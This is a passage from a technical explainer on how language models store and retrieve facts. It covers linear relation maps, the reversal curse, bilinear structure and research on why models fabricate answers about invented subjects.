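Below capacity, the blocks for different relations no longer fit side by side and have to share dimensions. The MLP can't separate them cleanly, so its output should be a mixture of several objects. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted three kinds of error:

- **Gating failure:** the model gives an object that belongs to the right subject but to another relation.
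- **Subject crowding:** it gives the object that one of the ten most similar subjects has for the right relation.
- **Attribute crowding:** it gives one of the ten objects most similar to the right one.

The test used 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. The three error-type columns show percentages of all errors, and the last column shows the correct object's rank when the model answered incorrectly.

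| Embeddings | Entries | Accuracy | Gating failure | Subject crowding | Attribute crowding | Median rank of right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
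| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answers | – | – | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | about 2,048 |

With 24, 32 and 48 entries, between 84% and 89% of the errors were of a predicted kind. Nearly all of those were gating failures, in which the model found the right subject but returned the wrong part of what it had stored about it. With 48 entries, a model gave an average of 36% of the probability to the right object and 34% to the same subject's 15 other objects, the mixture the theory predicts. The pattern was weaker in the smallest model, where about half the errors were of a predicted kind.

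Frozen embeddings produced far fewer gating failures at similar accuracy, so the errors give some indication of how a model stores its facts. But the rate with frozen embeddings, 39%, is still about a hundred times chance. An associative memory probably also produces these failures, because all questions about one subject share that subject's vector. Cross-talk from the subject's other facts falls on just 15 objects, while cross-talk from other subjects is spread over thousands.

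No one has tested whether any of this explains fabricated answers in real language models. Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance and leave the question to future work. Their example is a model that confuses one country's capital with another's. That would be a crowding error, but the two kinds of crowding together made up only 4% to 8% of the errors with learned embeddings.

The experiment also probably makes gating failures more likely than ordinary language would, because all 16 relations share the same objects and a model can't reject an object for being the wrong type. A real model is unlikely to name Alton, Illinois, as the instrument Miles Davis plays. If gating failures occur in real models, they should be most common between relations with the same type of object, such as a person's places of birth and death. Most importantly, the models had trained on every subject in the test,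 so the errors show how a model can garble facts it has seen. The same error can't occur for an invented person like Busu Bobaka, because the model has seen no facts about that person.

Nichani and colleagues found nearly the opposite error in a model that had not yet learned about its subjects. They prove that, when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified transformer first learns which objects go with each relation and ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would name a capital at random. In their experiment, each relation had eight possible objects, and the training loss stalled at the value expected from guessing evenly among them before the model learned the individual facts. They call this a hallucination stage, and its errors look more like fabricated answers about unfamiliar subjects than gating failures do. *Hallucination is a Consequence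 of Space-Optimality* (2026) analyses how limited memory can also lead a model to accept false statements as facts.

### Pretrained models may use both

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for geometric storage in five pretrained models: two Qwen models, two Llama models and Phi-4. They used 42 relations and 4,610 subjects, including people, companies and films. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the subject's hidden state directly into the unembedding vector for the first token of the object. (An LRE maps to the model's final hidden state instead, without training on the right answers.)

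Each probe's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the right token, so a probe that always ranked it second would score 0.5. On subjects not used in training, the average score at the best layer ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. For people, it was already 0.44 before the first layer, perhaps because a name is often a good clue to a person's language and country. The scores rose through the middle layers, which fits the earlier evidence for enrichment.

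The researchers had compiled these facts with Claude, so they repeated the test on three of the models with T-REx, a data set built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. For the languages a person speaks, the figure was about 85%.

Like other probe results, these are correlations, so they don't show that the models retrieve the objects as the theory describes. The relations also leave out people's parents and companies' CEOs, for which LREs fail. If every subject's vector held a separate code for each of its objects, all relations should be linear, so the theory in its simple form doesn't explain why LREs work so much better for capitals than for fathers.

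The theory also assumes that each subject has its own embedding, but most real subjects don't. The embedding table has rows for "Miles" and "Davis", but none for Miles Davis. In a small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on sentences about the same 42 relations, linear readout from the embeddings was right 71% of the time when names had several tokens, compared with over 97% in a similar experiment with one token per name.

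A pretrained model therefore has to use a lookup to build a vector for Miles Davis from the tokens of his name. Later layers can then select the requested object from the finished vector, as in geometric storage. Both accounts could be right, but about different layers. Google DeepMind's study of athletes fits this division, since the early MLP layers looked up the sport and a linear map could then extract it. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for geometric structure that forms in later layers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do too, and they suspect that transformers mix it with associative memory.

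In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found more evidence for an early lookup. They searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the best candidate neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Reversing and amplifying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron removed most of the model's recall about him but hardly affected its recall about Donald Trump. Across the whole set, 131 neurons passed this kind of test.

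The researchers also replaced the names in questions with "X", gave the X a generic entity vector, and activated a single neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the right entity's neuron put the correct answer among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron. One neuron can apparently give the model access to several facts about an entity, as one would expect if early layers look up the subject and later layers select the fact.

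However, Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the success rate, and the effects were weaker in the other six models they tested. Some of the neurons may also respond to a word rather than an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at that word.

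## How far does a learned relation carry over to other subjects and other relations?

An LRE computed from eight countries also gives the right capital for most other countries. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, asked whether such a map also works for other relations. They applied the linear map for each of 47 relations in GPT-J to the subjects of all the others. For instance, they applied the city-to-country map to first names, for which the right answer is the country where people with that name are usually born.

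The results fill a table with 47 rows and 47 columns. The entry in row $j$ and column $l$ is

$$F_{jl} = \text{share of relation } l\text{'s subjects for which map } j \text{ returns the right object}$$

(Christ and colleagues call this share faithfulness, although they check against the true object rather than the model's own answer.) If every map worked for exactly one relation, only the diagonal of the table would have high scores.

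### Maps that work for several relations

Most maps scored highest on their own relation, but several scores on other relations were above 0.7. To find out why, the researchers put together a larger set of 79 relations, deliberately including many that overlap. The high scores clustered within groups of related relations, and scores between unrelated groups were zero.

One block contained relations whose objects are countries, such as the country of a landmark and the country of a language. Another contained the relations that link adjectives and nouns to their opposites. The three maps for the gender people associate with occupations, university degrees and character traits all scored about 0.65 on each other's subjects, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. The same blocks appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

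From this, Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties rather than exact relations. A map for "country of X" returns the country associated with a city, a landmark or a name, whatever the connection is. Similarly, swapping the maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit barely changed their scores, which were only about 0.3 in either case. Maps for the exact relations should do worse when swapped, because the two colours can differ, as in a watermelon, which is green outside and red inside. The conclusion fits the finding by Rohweder and colleagues that an LRE's success depends largely on what information is already available in the subject representation.

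Some blocks are weaker evidence than others. The one for gender, for example, has only two possible answers. The blocks for opposites are more convincing, because the opposite of a noun is rarely the opposite of an adjective, so a map can't succeed on both by returning the same few words. Other blocks have little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because a superlative such as "biggest" often starts with the same token as the basic form. A map for the manufacturer of a chip also worked for the mathematician behind a theorem, since both tasks mostly require repeating part of the subject's name.

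The maps also don't always share a property that people recognize. The researchers expected relations about age to form a block, but the map from a grown animal to its young and the map from an occupation to a typical age had nothing in common. Relations about gender formed two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for people's names.

### Forty-seven maps in under a million numbers

If maps overlap, storing each one separately is wasteful. A matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them take up about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that multiply together to produce a matrix for any relation $r$. Leaving out the constant term, their simpler design amounts to

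$$W_r = P_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_k c_k(r)\,T_k\Big)P_{\text{in}}$$

The matrix $P_{\text{in}}$ reduces the subject representation from 4,096 numbers to, say, 100. The small matrices $T_k$ transform those 100 numbers, and $P_{\text{out}}$ expands the result back to 4,096. All relations share these matrices and differ only in the weights $c_k(r)$, which the network computes from an embedding of the relation. One configuration in the search over sizes uses 100 numbers for the subject, 100 for the object and 8 for the relation, which gives the network about 932,000 parameters.

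Networks with under a million parameters scored higher than the 47 original LREs, which averaged 0.41. The networks are not compressed copies of the original matrices. The researchers trained them directly on the correct objects, whereas each LRE came from eight examples. Their small size is also less remarkable than it sounds, because keeping only the two strongest directions of each matrix would already reduce the 47 maps to about 770,000 numbers. But the networks also scored higher than separately trained maps with the same restriction, so sharing parts between relations does help, even in the original data set, where few relations overlap.

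On subjects that the networks hadn't seen in training, their average score across the 79 relations was only 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common object. They beat this guess on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on the other 22. Much of the accuracy on the training data therefore probably comes from memorizing individual pairs.

Christ and colleagues also tested new relations by training a network on about three quarters of the 79 relations and having it produce maps for the remaining 20 from their embeddings alone. On 15 of the 20, these maps did better than always giving the most common answer. However, the network succeeded only when a new relation was so close to one in the training data that the two maps were interchangeable, so it had learned to pick a suitable existing map rather than construct a new one.

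Arithmetic relations were the exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 9", a network produced maps for unseen additions and subtractions that were right 96% of the time on average. When the researchers gave the relations random embeddings, the network could still memorize its training data but did far worse on new pairs. A network can work out the map for "plus 7" from the maps for "plus 6" and "plus 8" because these relations have an obvious order, which relations such as "father of" lack.

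### From a city to a country

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, studied a linear map between a model's answers to two different questions. They gave Llama 3 models the prompts "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of" and recorded the logits for 242 cities and 128 countries. They did this for 10,000 different words in place of X and used half of them to fit a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$:

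$$\text{country logits}(X) \approx W\cdot\text{city logits}(X) + b$$

Each entry of $W$ gives the change in one country's logit when one city's logit rises by 1. On the other half of the words, the predicted and actual country logits correlated at 0.89. Most of the words, such as "Lit", don't name anyone with a known address. The map therefore describes how the model's city and country logits vary together, even when there is no correct answer.

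$W$ can fit well and still contain incorrect geography. The correct country had the largest weight for only 42% of cities. Shanghai's largest weight was for China, but Seattle's was for Uruguay, followed by Serbia and Kosovo, and Indianapolis's was for India.

The map also survived further training. A $W$ and $b$ fitted to Llama-3-8B before post-training still predicted the country logits of the instruction-tuned version. This has an important consequence. If the same equation holds before and after a model learns something new, subtracting one version from the other removes the constant:

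$$\Delta\,\text{country logits} \approx W\cdot\Delta\,\text{city logits}$$

So teaching the model where someone lives should also change its answer about the country, in proportion to the weights in $W$. For single training steps, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.79.

Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on one kind of statement and tested it on another to see whether whole answers change too. The last column shows the success rate expected by chance.

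| Trained on → tested on | Correlation of logits | Correct answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| City in English → city in Spanish | 0.70 | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| CEO → company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Fruit of the same colour → colour | 0.48 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| X + 1 → X + 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

The model gave the right country for more than half of the new cities, although the training text never named the country. The last row shows that correlation isn't enough. Its $W$ mostly links each number to itself, so a model that learns "X + 1 = 5" also becomes more likely to answer "X + 2 = 5".

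Likewise, when the model learned that someone lives in Indianapolis, it moved towards India as the country. In a test case of this kind, where the city was American and the model answered India, the weight was 0.15 for India and −0.05 for the USA. If training raised that city's logit by 10 and left the other cities' logits unchanged, India's logit would rise by 1.5 and the USA's would fall by 0.5. For another American city, with a weight of 0.58 for the USA, the same increase would raise the USA's logit by 5.8.

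Generalization and fabrication thus come from the same multiplication. The model infers China from Shanghai in the same way that it infers India from Indianapolis, and the only difference is whether the entry in $W$ happens to be true. Training that weakened the whole link between cities and countries would prevent the correct inference as well as the false one.

The wrong entry probably arose because "Indianapolis" and "India" begin with the same letters. Peng and colleagues replaced all of Llama 3's middle layers with one small network, kept the model's token vectors, and trained the network on matching pairs of cities and countries. It then gave the right country for 98% of new examples. When they paired the cities with the wrong countries, such as Shanghai with Japan, accuracy fell to 23%. Generalizing to new cities therefore seems to depend heavily on relations already present in the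 token vectors. In a separate test on fragments of words, the logits still had a correlation of 0.87, but no new facts carried over correctly.

A correct entry may not be enough to produce a correct answer. For Helsinki, the largest weight was for Finland, but the model answered Sweden because it assigned Sweden a much higher probability to begin with. The reverse happened for Karnataka, an Indian state that the data set treats as a city. Its largest weight was for Rwanda, but the model correctly answered India, a much more common word.

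Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found similar errors even when the words did not resemble each other. They taught five models where fictional people live, and added a second fact for a fifth of those people. When the second fact was that the people in Paris speak French, the models inferred that other Parisians speak French. When the second fact was unrelated to where people live, such as a programming language assigned by country, the models tended to extend that pattern too.

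For each new person, the models ranked ten possible answers from 0 to 9, so a random order would put the expected answer at 4.5 on average. The expected answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for true pairs of cities and languages. For countries and programming languages, it ranged from 0.15 in OLMo-7B to 3.63 in Qwen-2-7B. When the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, Qwen-2-7B did no better than chance (4.55), so earlier knowledge can block a false pattern. It is a little harsh to call the other inferences hallucinations, since the training data contained no exceptions to the pattern, but the models did treat a coincidence as a rule after seeing only a few examples per group.

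These errors concern people a model has just learned about, so they don't yet explain what happens with Busu Bobaka, about whom it has learned nothing.

### Why a fact may work in only one direction

A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also name her son, but a language model may not be able to. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." The largest model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When models had learned the facts with the name first, giving them the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

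The training data contained 30 paraphrases of each fact and included other facts in both orders, from which the model could have learned that facts are reversible. Its failure to reverse facts therefore isn't due to a lack of paraphrases or examples. The model could also follow the logic, since it could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real celebrities. GPT-4 named a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parents and children. When they gave it the parent's name instead, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. GPT-4 may have refused some questions to protect people's privacy, but Llama base models, which were not trained to refuse such questions, showed the same gap. A name like Mary Lee Pfeiffer can be almost as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one, even though the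 relevant fact was in its training data.

A simple explanation is that models learn by predicting the next word. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B from A but doesn't directly train it to predict A from B. In terms of enrichment, the sentence about Tom Cruise's mother trains the model to add her name to the representation of "Tom Cruise", but not to add "Tom Cruise" to the representation of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". More text doesn't automatically solve the problem, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, and that training on reversed text as well helps.

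Inverting an LRE, as researchers do to compute edits, doesn't solve it either, because the inverse applies to output vectors and a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer starts from the representation of her name.

### Maps that work both ways

The simplest map that works in both directions is a translation vector, as in the example of Madrid and Paris. The relation is a fixed vector $v_r$ that leads from subject to object, and subtracting it leads back:

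$$o \approx s + v_r, \qquad s \approx o - v_r$$

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that models solve some tasks, including naming capitals and forming past tenses, largely by adding a vector for the relation in their MLP layers. According to *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), this arithmetic works well only in the part of a hidden state that represents meaning, since the rest encodes things like spelling.

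A translation vector can't describe every relation. If two athletes play basketball, then $s_1 + v_r$ and $s_2 + v_r$ must both equal the vector for basketball, which is possible only if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the same. The vectors in a real model only have to match roughly, but the problem grows with the number of subjects that share an object.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, therefore tested a more flexible structure. In a bilinear map, a matrix $M_r$ assigns a score to a pair of hidden states, one for the subject and one for the object:

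$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

The score should be close to 1 if the fact is true and close to 0 if it is false. Because the score is a single number, transposing the whole expression doesn't change it:

$$s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$$

The same matrix can thus be read in both directions. Suppose Tom has the vector $(1, 0)$, his mother Mary has $(0, 1)$, and the matrix for "mother" is

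$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 1 when Tom is the subject and Mary is the object. It is 0 when they are exchanged, correctly, because Tom isn't Mary's mother. Transposing the matrix moves its 1 to the lower left corner and swaps the two scores, so the transposed matrix represents "child". Multiplying matrices can also combine relations. For example, the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should represent "father", if each child's father is the mother's husband.

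Kim and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn such a structure by training models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family had ten members and 36 facts about eight relations, in sentences such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". For half the families, the training data left out every fact that named someone's father or mother. The models had to infer these from the other facts, for example by reversing "son" facts to identify the parents and using the marriages to tell father from mother.

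All 27 models memorized the training data perfectly, but their accuracy on the missing parents varied greatly. The decisive setting was weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero during training and so discourages solutions that need many large weights. Models with a weight decay below 1.0 consistently failed, while at higher values some reached almost perfect accuracy and others still failed, depending on their random starting weights.

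The researchers then compared a model that had learned to reverse facts (over 98% accuracy) with one that hadn't (under 40%). They fitted matrices $M_r$ to the hidden states of 125 families and tested them on 125 others. In the successful model, the bilinear map identified the right person over 95% of the time in the middle layers. LREs and translation vectors stayed near or below one third, the rate expected from knowing only the family and the relation. None of the three methods worked well in the unsuccessful model. In the successful model's middle layers, the transposed matrix for "husband" also worked for "wife", and products of matrices worked for combined relations.

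The difference also affected editing. Kim and colleagues changed who a woman's husband was by training a single MLP layer in each model on the new fact. Both models learned it almost perfectly. The successful model usually also named her as the new husband's wife and him as the children's father, but the other model almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear map explained 94% of the variation in how well edits spread to related facts.

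This is still a correlation, because nobody removed the bilinear structure to see whether reversal would fail. The structure and the spreading of edits could both result from something else that the successful models learned. Edits also worked best in layers 1 to 4, whereas the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to change a person's representation while it is still forming. They say they don't know whether large pretrained models contain bilinear structure.

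A model can learn to answer reversed questions without such a structure. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in missing words, which sometimes required predicting the name that came first in a fact from the one that came second. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45% in Gemma-3 4B and 86% in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. When the name that came first was never hidden, accuracy dropped to zero.

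They then compared the hidden states just before the answer for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and the difference between them didn't stand out from differences between other facts. The models seem to have stored the fact twice. However, they were testing for a characteristic difference between vectors, as a translation would produce, and could have missed a matrix that works in both directions. The result therefore doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding in differently trained models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that attention in both directions doesn't eliminate reversal failures, and that editing a fact can leave its reverse unchanged.

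Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a pretrained model to reverse facts without training it on the reversed facts. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on facts about roughly 100 invented couples, along with statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". When asked for Bob's wife, the model was right about half the time, compared with almost never when it was trained on only the original facts. Accuracy again depended on weight decay, ranging from 12% to 55%.

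The names mattered even more. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a number that fits in a single token, but only 10% when names had three tokens. The added statements also caused errors. Because the answer to "The wife of Alice's husband" already appears in the question, the model sometimes repeated the name it saw and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

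## What does the model do when it does not know the subject?

Mistral Small 3 replied that Busu Bobaka is a YouTuber, although Lu and colleagues had made up the name and nothing in the model's weights links it to a profession. They suspect that the relation affects how easily a model makes up an answer. If the relation is linear, a single map leads from any subject representation to an object, so the model can easily produce a plausible answer even for a subject that doesn't exist. If the relation is nonlinear, the model has to retrieve a fact it stored for that particular subject, and when there is none, declining to answer is easier.

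If they are right, models should invent sports and instruments more readily than fathers and chief executives.

### An unfamiliar musician in the toy map

The invented two-dimensional example from earlier illustrates the idea. Its map for "plays the instrument" was

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = 2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}s + \begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its two outputs were the logits for "trumpet" and "guitar". Suppose the model knows nothing about a musician, whose representation is $(0,0)$. The map returns $(4,1)$, and softmax turns this into a probability of 95% for "trumpet". Suppose a second unfamiliar name happens to look a little like the names of guitarists, which gives it the representation $(0,2)$. The map returns $(4,5)$, and "guitar" wins with 73%.

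The margins are smaller than for Miles Davis, whose logits were 10 and −3. Still, you can't tell from the first result that the 95% is based on no information. This map has no output for "I don't know", so a model that declines to answer must get the signal to do so from somewhere else.

In a real LRE, the musician at $(0,0)$ corresponds to the anchor alone. In the experiment by Rohweder and colleagues, the anchor alone gave no country's capital correctly. It could hardly have been right more than once, because it hardly changes from one country to the next and each country has a different capital. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a map can answer without knowing the subject. For athletes' positions, the anchor alone was sometimes right, apparently because it gave the same answer for everyone. The researchers computed 500 anchors from different reference athletes,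 and each got exactly 7 of the 24 positions right.

A fabricated answer only has to be plausible, so it matters whether the anchor for "capital" returns a capital, even the wrong one. The experiment doesn't show this because it counted only correct answers.

A representation of zero is also unrealistic. An unfamiliar name may instead get a representation close to the average for its type, and the map then returns roughly the average of the model's outputs for the reference subjects. For sports, this average probably favours a common sport, but for capitals the output is hard to guess.

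### 3,000 questions about invented subjects

To test their prediction, Lu and colleagues built SyntHal, a data set with 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. They had ChatGPT generate lists of name parts, removed those that pointed to real entities, and combined the rest into names of people, companies, landmarks, products, stars and superheroes. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 prompts, all about superheroes such as Captain Lake.

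Four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were told to answer each question with a single short phrase, and they always output the most probable next token. One reply placed an invented star in the real constellation Scorpius, and another named a chief executive for an invented company.

They measured linearity separately, with the maps that they had fitted to real facts by regression. For each fact, $s$ is the subject's hidden state from a middle layer and $o$ the object's from a late one. A relation's linearity score is the average improvement that its map, $Ws + b$, brings on the facts left out of the fit, $E$:

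$$\Delta\cos = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j \in E}\Big[\cos(Ws_j + b,\; o_j) - \cos(s_j,\; o_j)\Big]$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the cosine between a musician's representation and the representation of the right instrument is 0.1, and the map raises it to 0.8, that musician contributes 0.7 to the average.

For each model, they then compared the linearity scores of the 15 relations with the fabrication rates, meaning the share of replies that gave a specific answer. The intervals in the table show how much the correlation varies when the 15 relations are resampled at random.

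| Model | Fabrication rate | Correlation with linearity | 95% interval | Fabrication rate without the short-phrase instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 64% | 0.66 | 0.19 to 0.95 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21% | 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.94 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87% | 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.84 | 27% |

All four models fabricated more often about the more linear relations. An earlier version of the study, with six relations and a simpler map, had found correlations of 0.78 to 0.82. The trend held when more relations were added, but it weakened in three of the models. It doesn't depend on any single relation, since the correlations stayed between 0.52 and 0.88 when the researchers left out one relation at a time. The relation between superheroes and their archenemies fit the trend worst in Gemma, where leaving it out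 raised the correlation to 0.80.

The short-phrase instruction clearly encourages fabrication, but it doesn't create the pattern. Without the instruction, the correlation was still between 0.66 and 0.80 in three of the models, while Llama fabricated so rarely that there were almost no fabrications to correlate.

The pattern also appears before instruction tuning. The correlation was 0.81 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, higher than in the instruction-tuned version. Among larger models, it was 0.90 in Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters) and 0.58 in Mistral Large (123 billion). Both Mistral models refused only about a third of the questions.

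The appearance of the names doesn't explain the trend, at least as far as ratings by Gemini capture it. The names of invented stars and superheroes may look less real than those of invented people, and a model could be reacting to that, so the researchers had Gemini rate every name on five qualities, such as how fictional it sounded and how well it suited a person or a company. Controlling for any one of these ratings left a correlation of 0.67 to 0.70 across the four models together, and controlling for the length of the name or question gave similar figures.

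### Wrong answers about real subjects

If a map or something like it produces the wrong answers, they should still be of the right type. Lu and colleagues checked this on questions about real subjects. The same four models gave 13,960 answers that didn't match the data set, and 80.9% of these were of the right type. For example, one model wrongly gave a person's occupation as fashion designer. One of the exceptions gave an athlete's position as a vice presidency at the publisher Condé Nast.

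More linear relations had a larger share of wrong answers of the right type, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. Gemini classified the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 87% of the time on whether an answer was plausible. A second rating, based only on whether an answer named something that publicly exists, gave nearly the same correlations.

This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits many others. Relation heads, which make objects of the right type more likely whatever the subject, would produce such errors too. Some of the 13,960 answers may also be correct but missing from the data set.

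Excluding refusals, the models also answered questions about real subjects more accurately when the relation was more linear. The earlier version of the study suggests that facts fitting a general pattern are easier to learn than facts the model has to memorize separately, so the model gets more of them right. Frequency could also contribute, since Merullo and colleagues found that it correlates with linearity.

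A user can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a model's good record. Someone who tests a model on well-known athletes will find it reliable about their sports, but an athlete's sport is also the kind of fact it is especially likely to make up when it has never encountered the athlete.

### Small answer spaces

The most obvious alternative to the linearity hypothesis is that some answers are easier to guess. There are only a few popular sports, but a father could have any of thousands of names.

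The earlier example with invented logits shows how this could matter without any map. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation alone contributed 3.5 to "football" and 3.0 each to "basketball" and "golf". For an unfamiliar athlete, the subject contributes nothing. If the first token of a refusal has a logit of 3.0, "football" gets 35% of the probability and the refusal 21%, so the model answers "football".

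Suppose the question is about the athlete's father instead, and the relation contributes a logit of 1.0 to each of 100 first names. The refusal keeps its logit of 3.0. Each name now has a probability of about 0.9% and the refusal has 7%, so a model that always picks the most probable token will decline. A model that samples from these probabilities would name a father 93% of the time. In this example, the different results for sports and fathers come entirely from the number of candidates and the rule for choosing among them.

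A relation can get a high linearity score just because its objects have similar representations, as a handful of sports might. A map that returns their average for every subject will then score well. Lu and colleagues raised this problem in the first version of their study and added controls in the second.

They tested whether linearity still helped to predict the fabrication rate after controlling for four measures of each relation's answer space, alone or in pairs. The strictest control was the effective number of objects, which equals 8 for a relation with eight equally common objects and falls towards 1 as a single object becomes more dominant. Together with the differences between models, it explained 61% of the variation in fabrication rates. Adding linearity raised this to 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$).

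Adding linearity to the other measures or pairs of measures significantly raised the explained variation, from 52–59% to about 64%. But these tests treat the 60 combinations of model and relation as independent, although there are only 15 relations and each has the same answer space in every model. The evidence for a separate effect of linearity is therefore probably weaker than the $p$-values suggest.

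The controls don't show that answer space is the real cause either. Linearity predicts fabrication about as well as the best measure of answer space, and the two are too closely connected to separate with 15 relations. Relations that are highly linear despite having many possible answers, such as regular word forms, would help separate them, but SyntHal covers only facts.

### Salience and the habit of answering

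Rohweder and colleagues believe that an LRE works when the subject already makes the answer salient, so linearity mostly reflects salience. This can't directly explain why a model fabricates an answer about an invented subject, because there is no true answer that could be salient. But if they are right, a high linearity score for sports may show only that models represent real athletes' sports prominently, not that they store the relation more abstractly.

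The correlation might then come from habit. Models more often answer a question correctly when the relation is linear, so in training they may learn that they can usually answer a question about someone's sport but not one about someone's father. This explanation is speculative. Such a habit would have to begin in pretraining, because the base version of Llama shows the correlation so strongly.

A model might have several partial shortcuts for a relation even if the relation's overall linearity score is low. Lu and colleagues found that a single map can fit one part of a relation much better than another, with particularly large differences for fathers, mothers, company headquarters and the makers of products. Using separate maps for cars and for software and technology products, instead of one map for all products, improved the linearity scores only slightly, by less than 0.02.

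### Does the answer come from the subject at all?

None of the SyntHal experiments examined the models' internals while the models fabricated answers. The researchers fitted their maps to real subjects and never applied them to invented ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations are suggestive, not direct evidence of the mechanism.

A more direct test would apply the fitted map for professions to the hidden state at "Bobaka" and check whether it returns the profession in the model's answer. If it did so for most invented people, and matched more often than always guessing the most common profession, the hypothesis would be much more convincing. Researchers could then change the hidden state along the directions that affect the map's output and check whether the fabricated profession changes as predicted.

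In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) intervened on models as they answered questions about invented people, and their results challenge the linear-map account. They tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on subjects from a name generator. They kept only answers that a model gave consistently across several phrasings and that a shortcut could explain. One type of shortcut relies on the name, such as assuming that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea. The other relies on the wording of the prompt, such as answering "London" after "was born in" regardless of the person.

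They then repeated the experiments that earlier researchers had used to trace the recall of facts. For facts that GPT-2 XL had probably memorized, blocking the last position from reading the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80%. The same block made little difference to the model's consistent answers about invented people. In causal tracing, the middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name had a clear effect for memorized facts. For invented people, no position was decisive, and the answer seemed to come from late MLP layers at the last position.

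If an answer barely depends on the subject representation, the Jacobian at that representation is close to zero, and the output of a linear map is almost entirely its constant term. This is compatible with the anchor and with the relation column in the Michael Jordan example. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model processes an invented subject with the same matrix as a real one.

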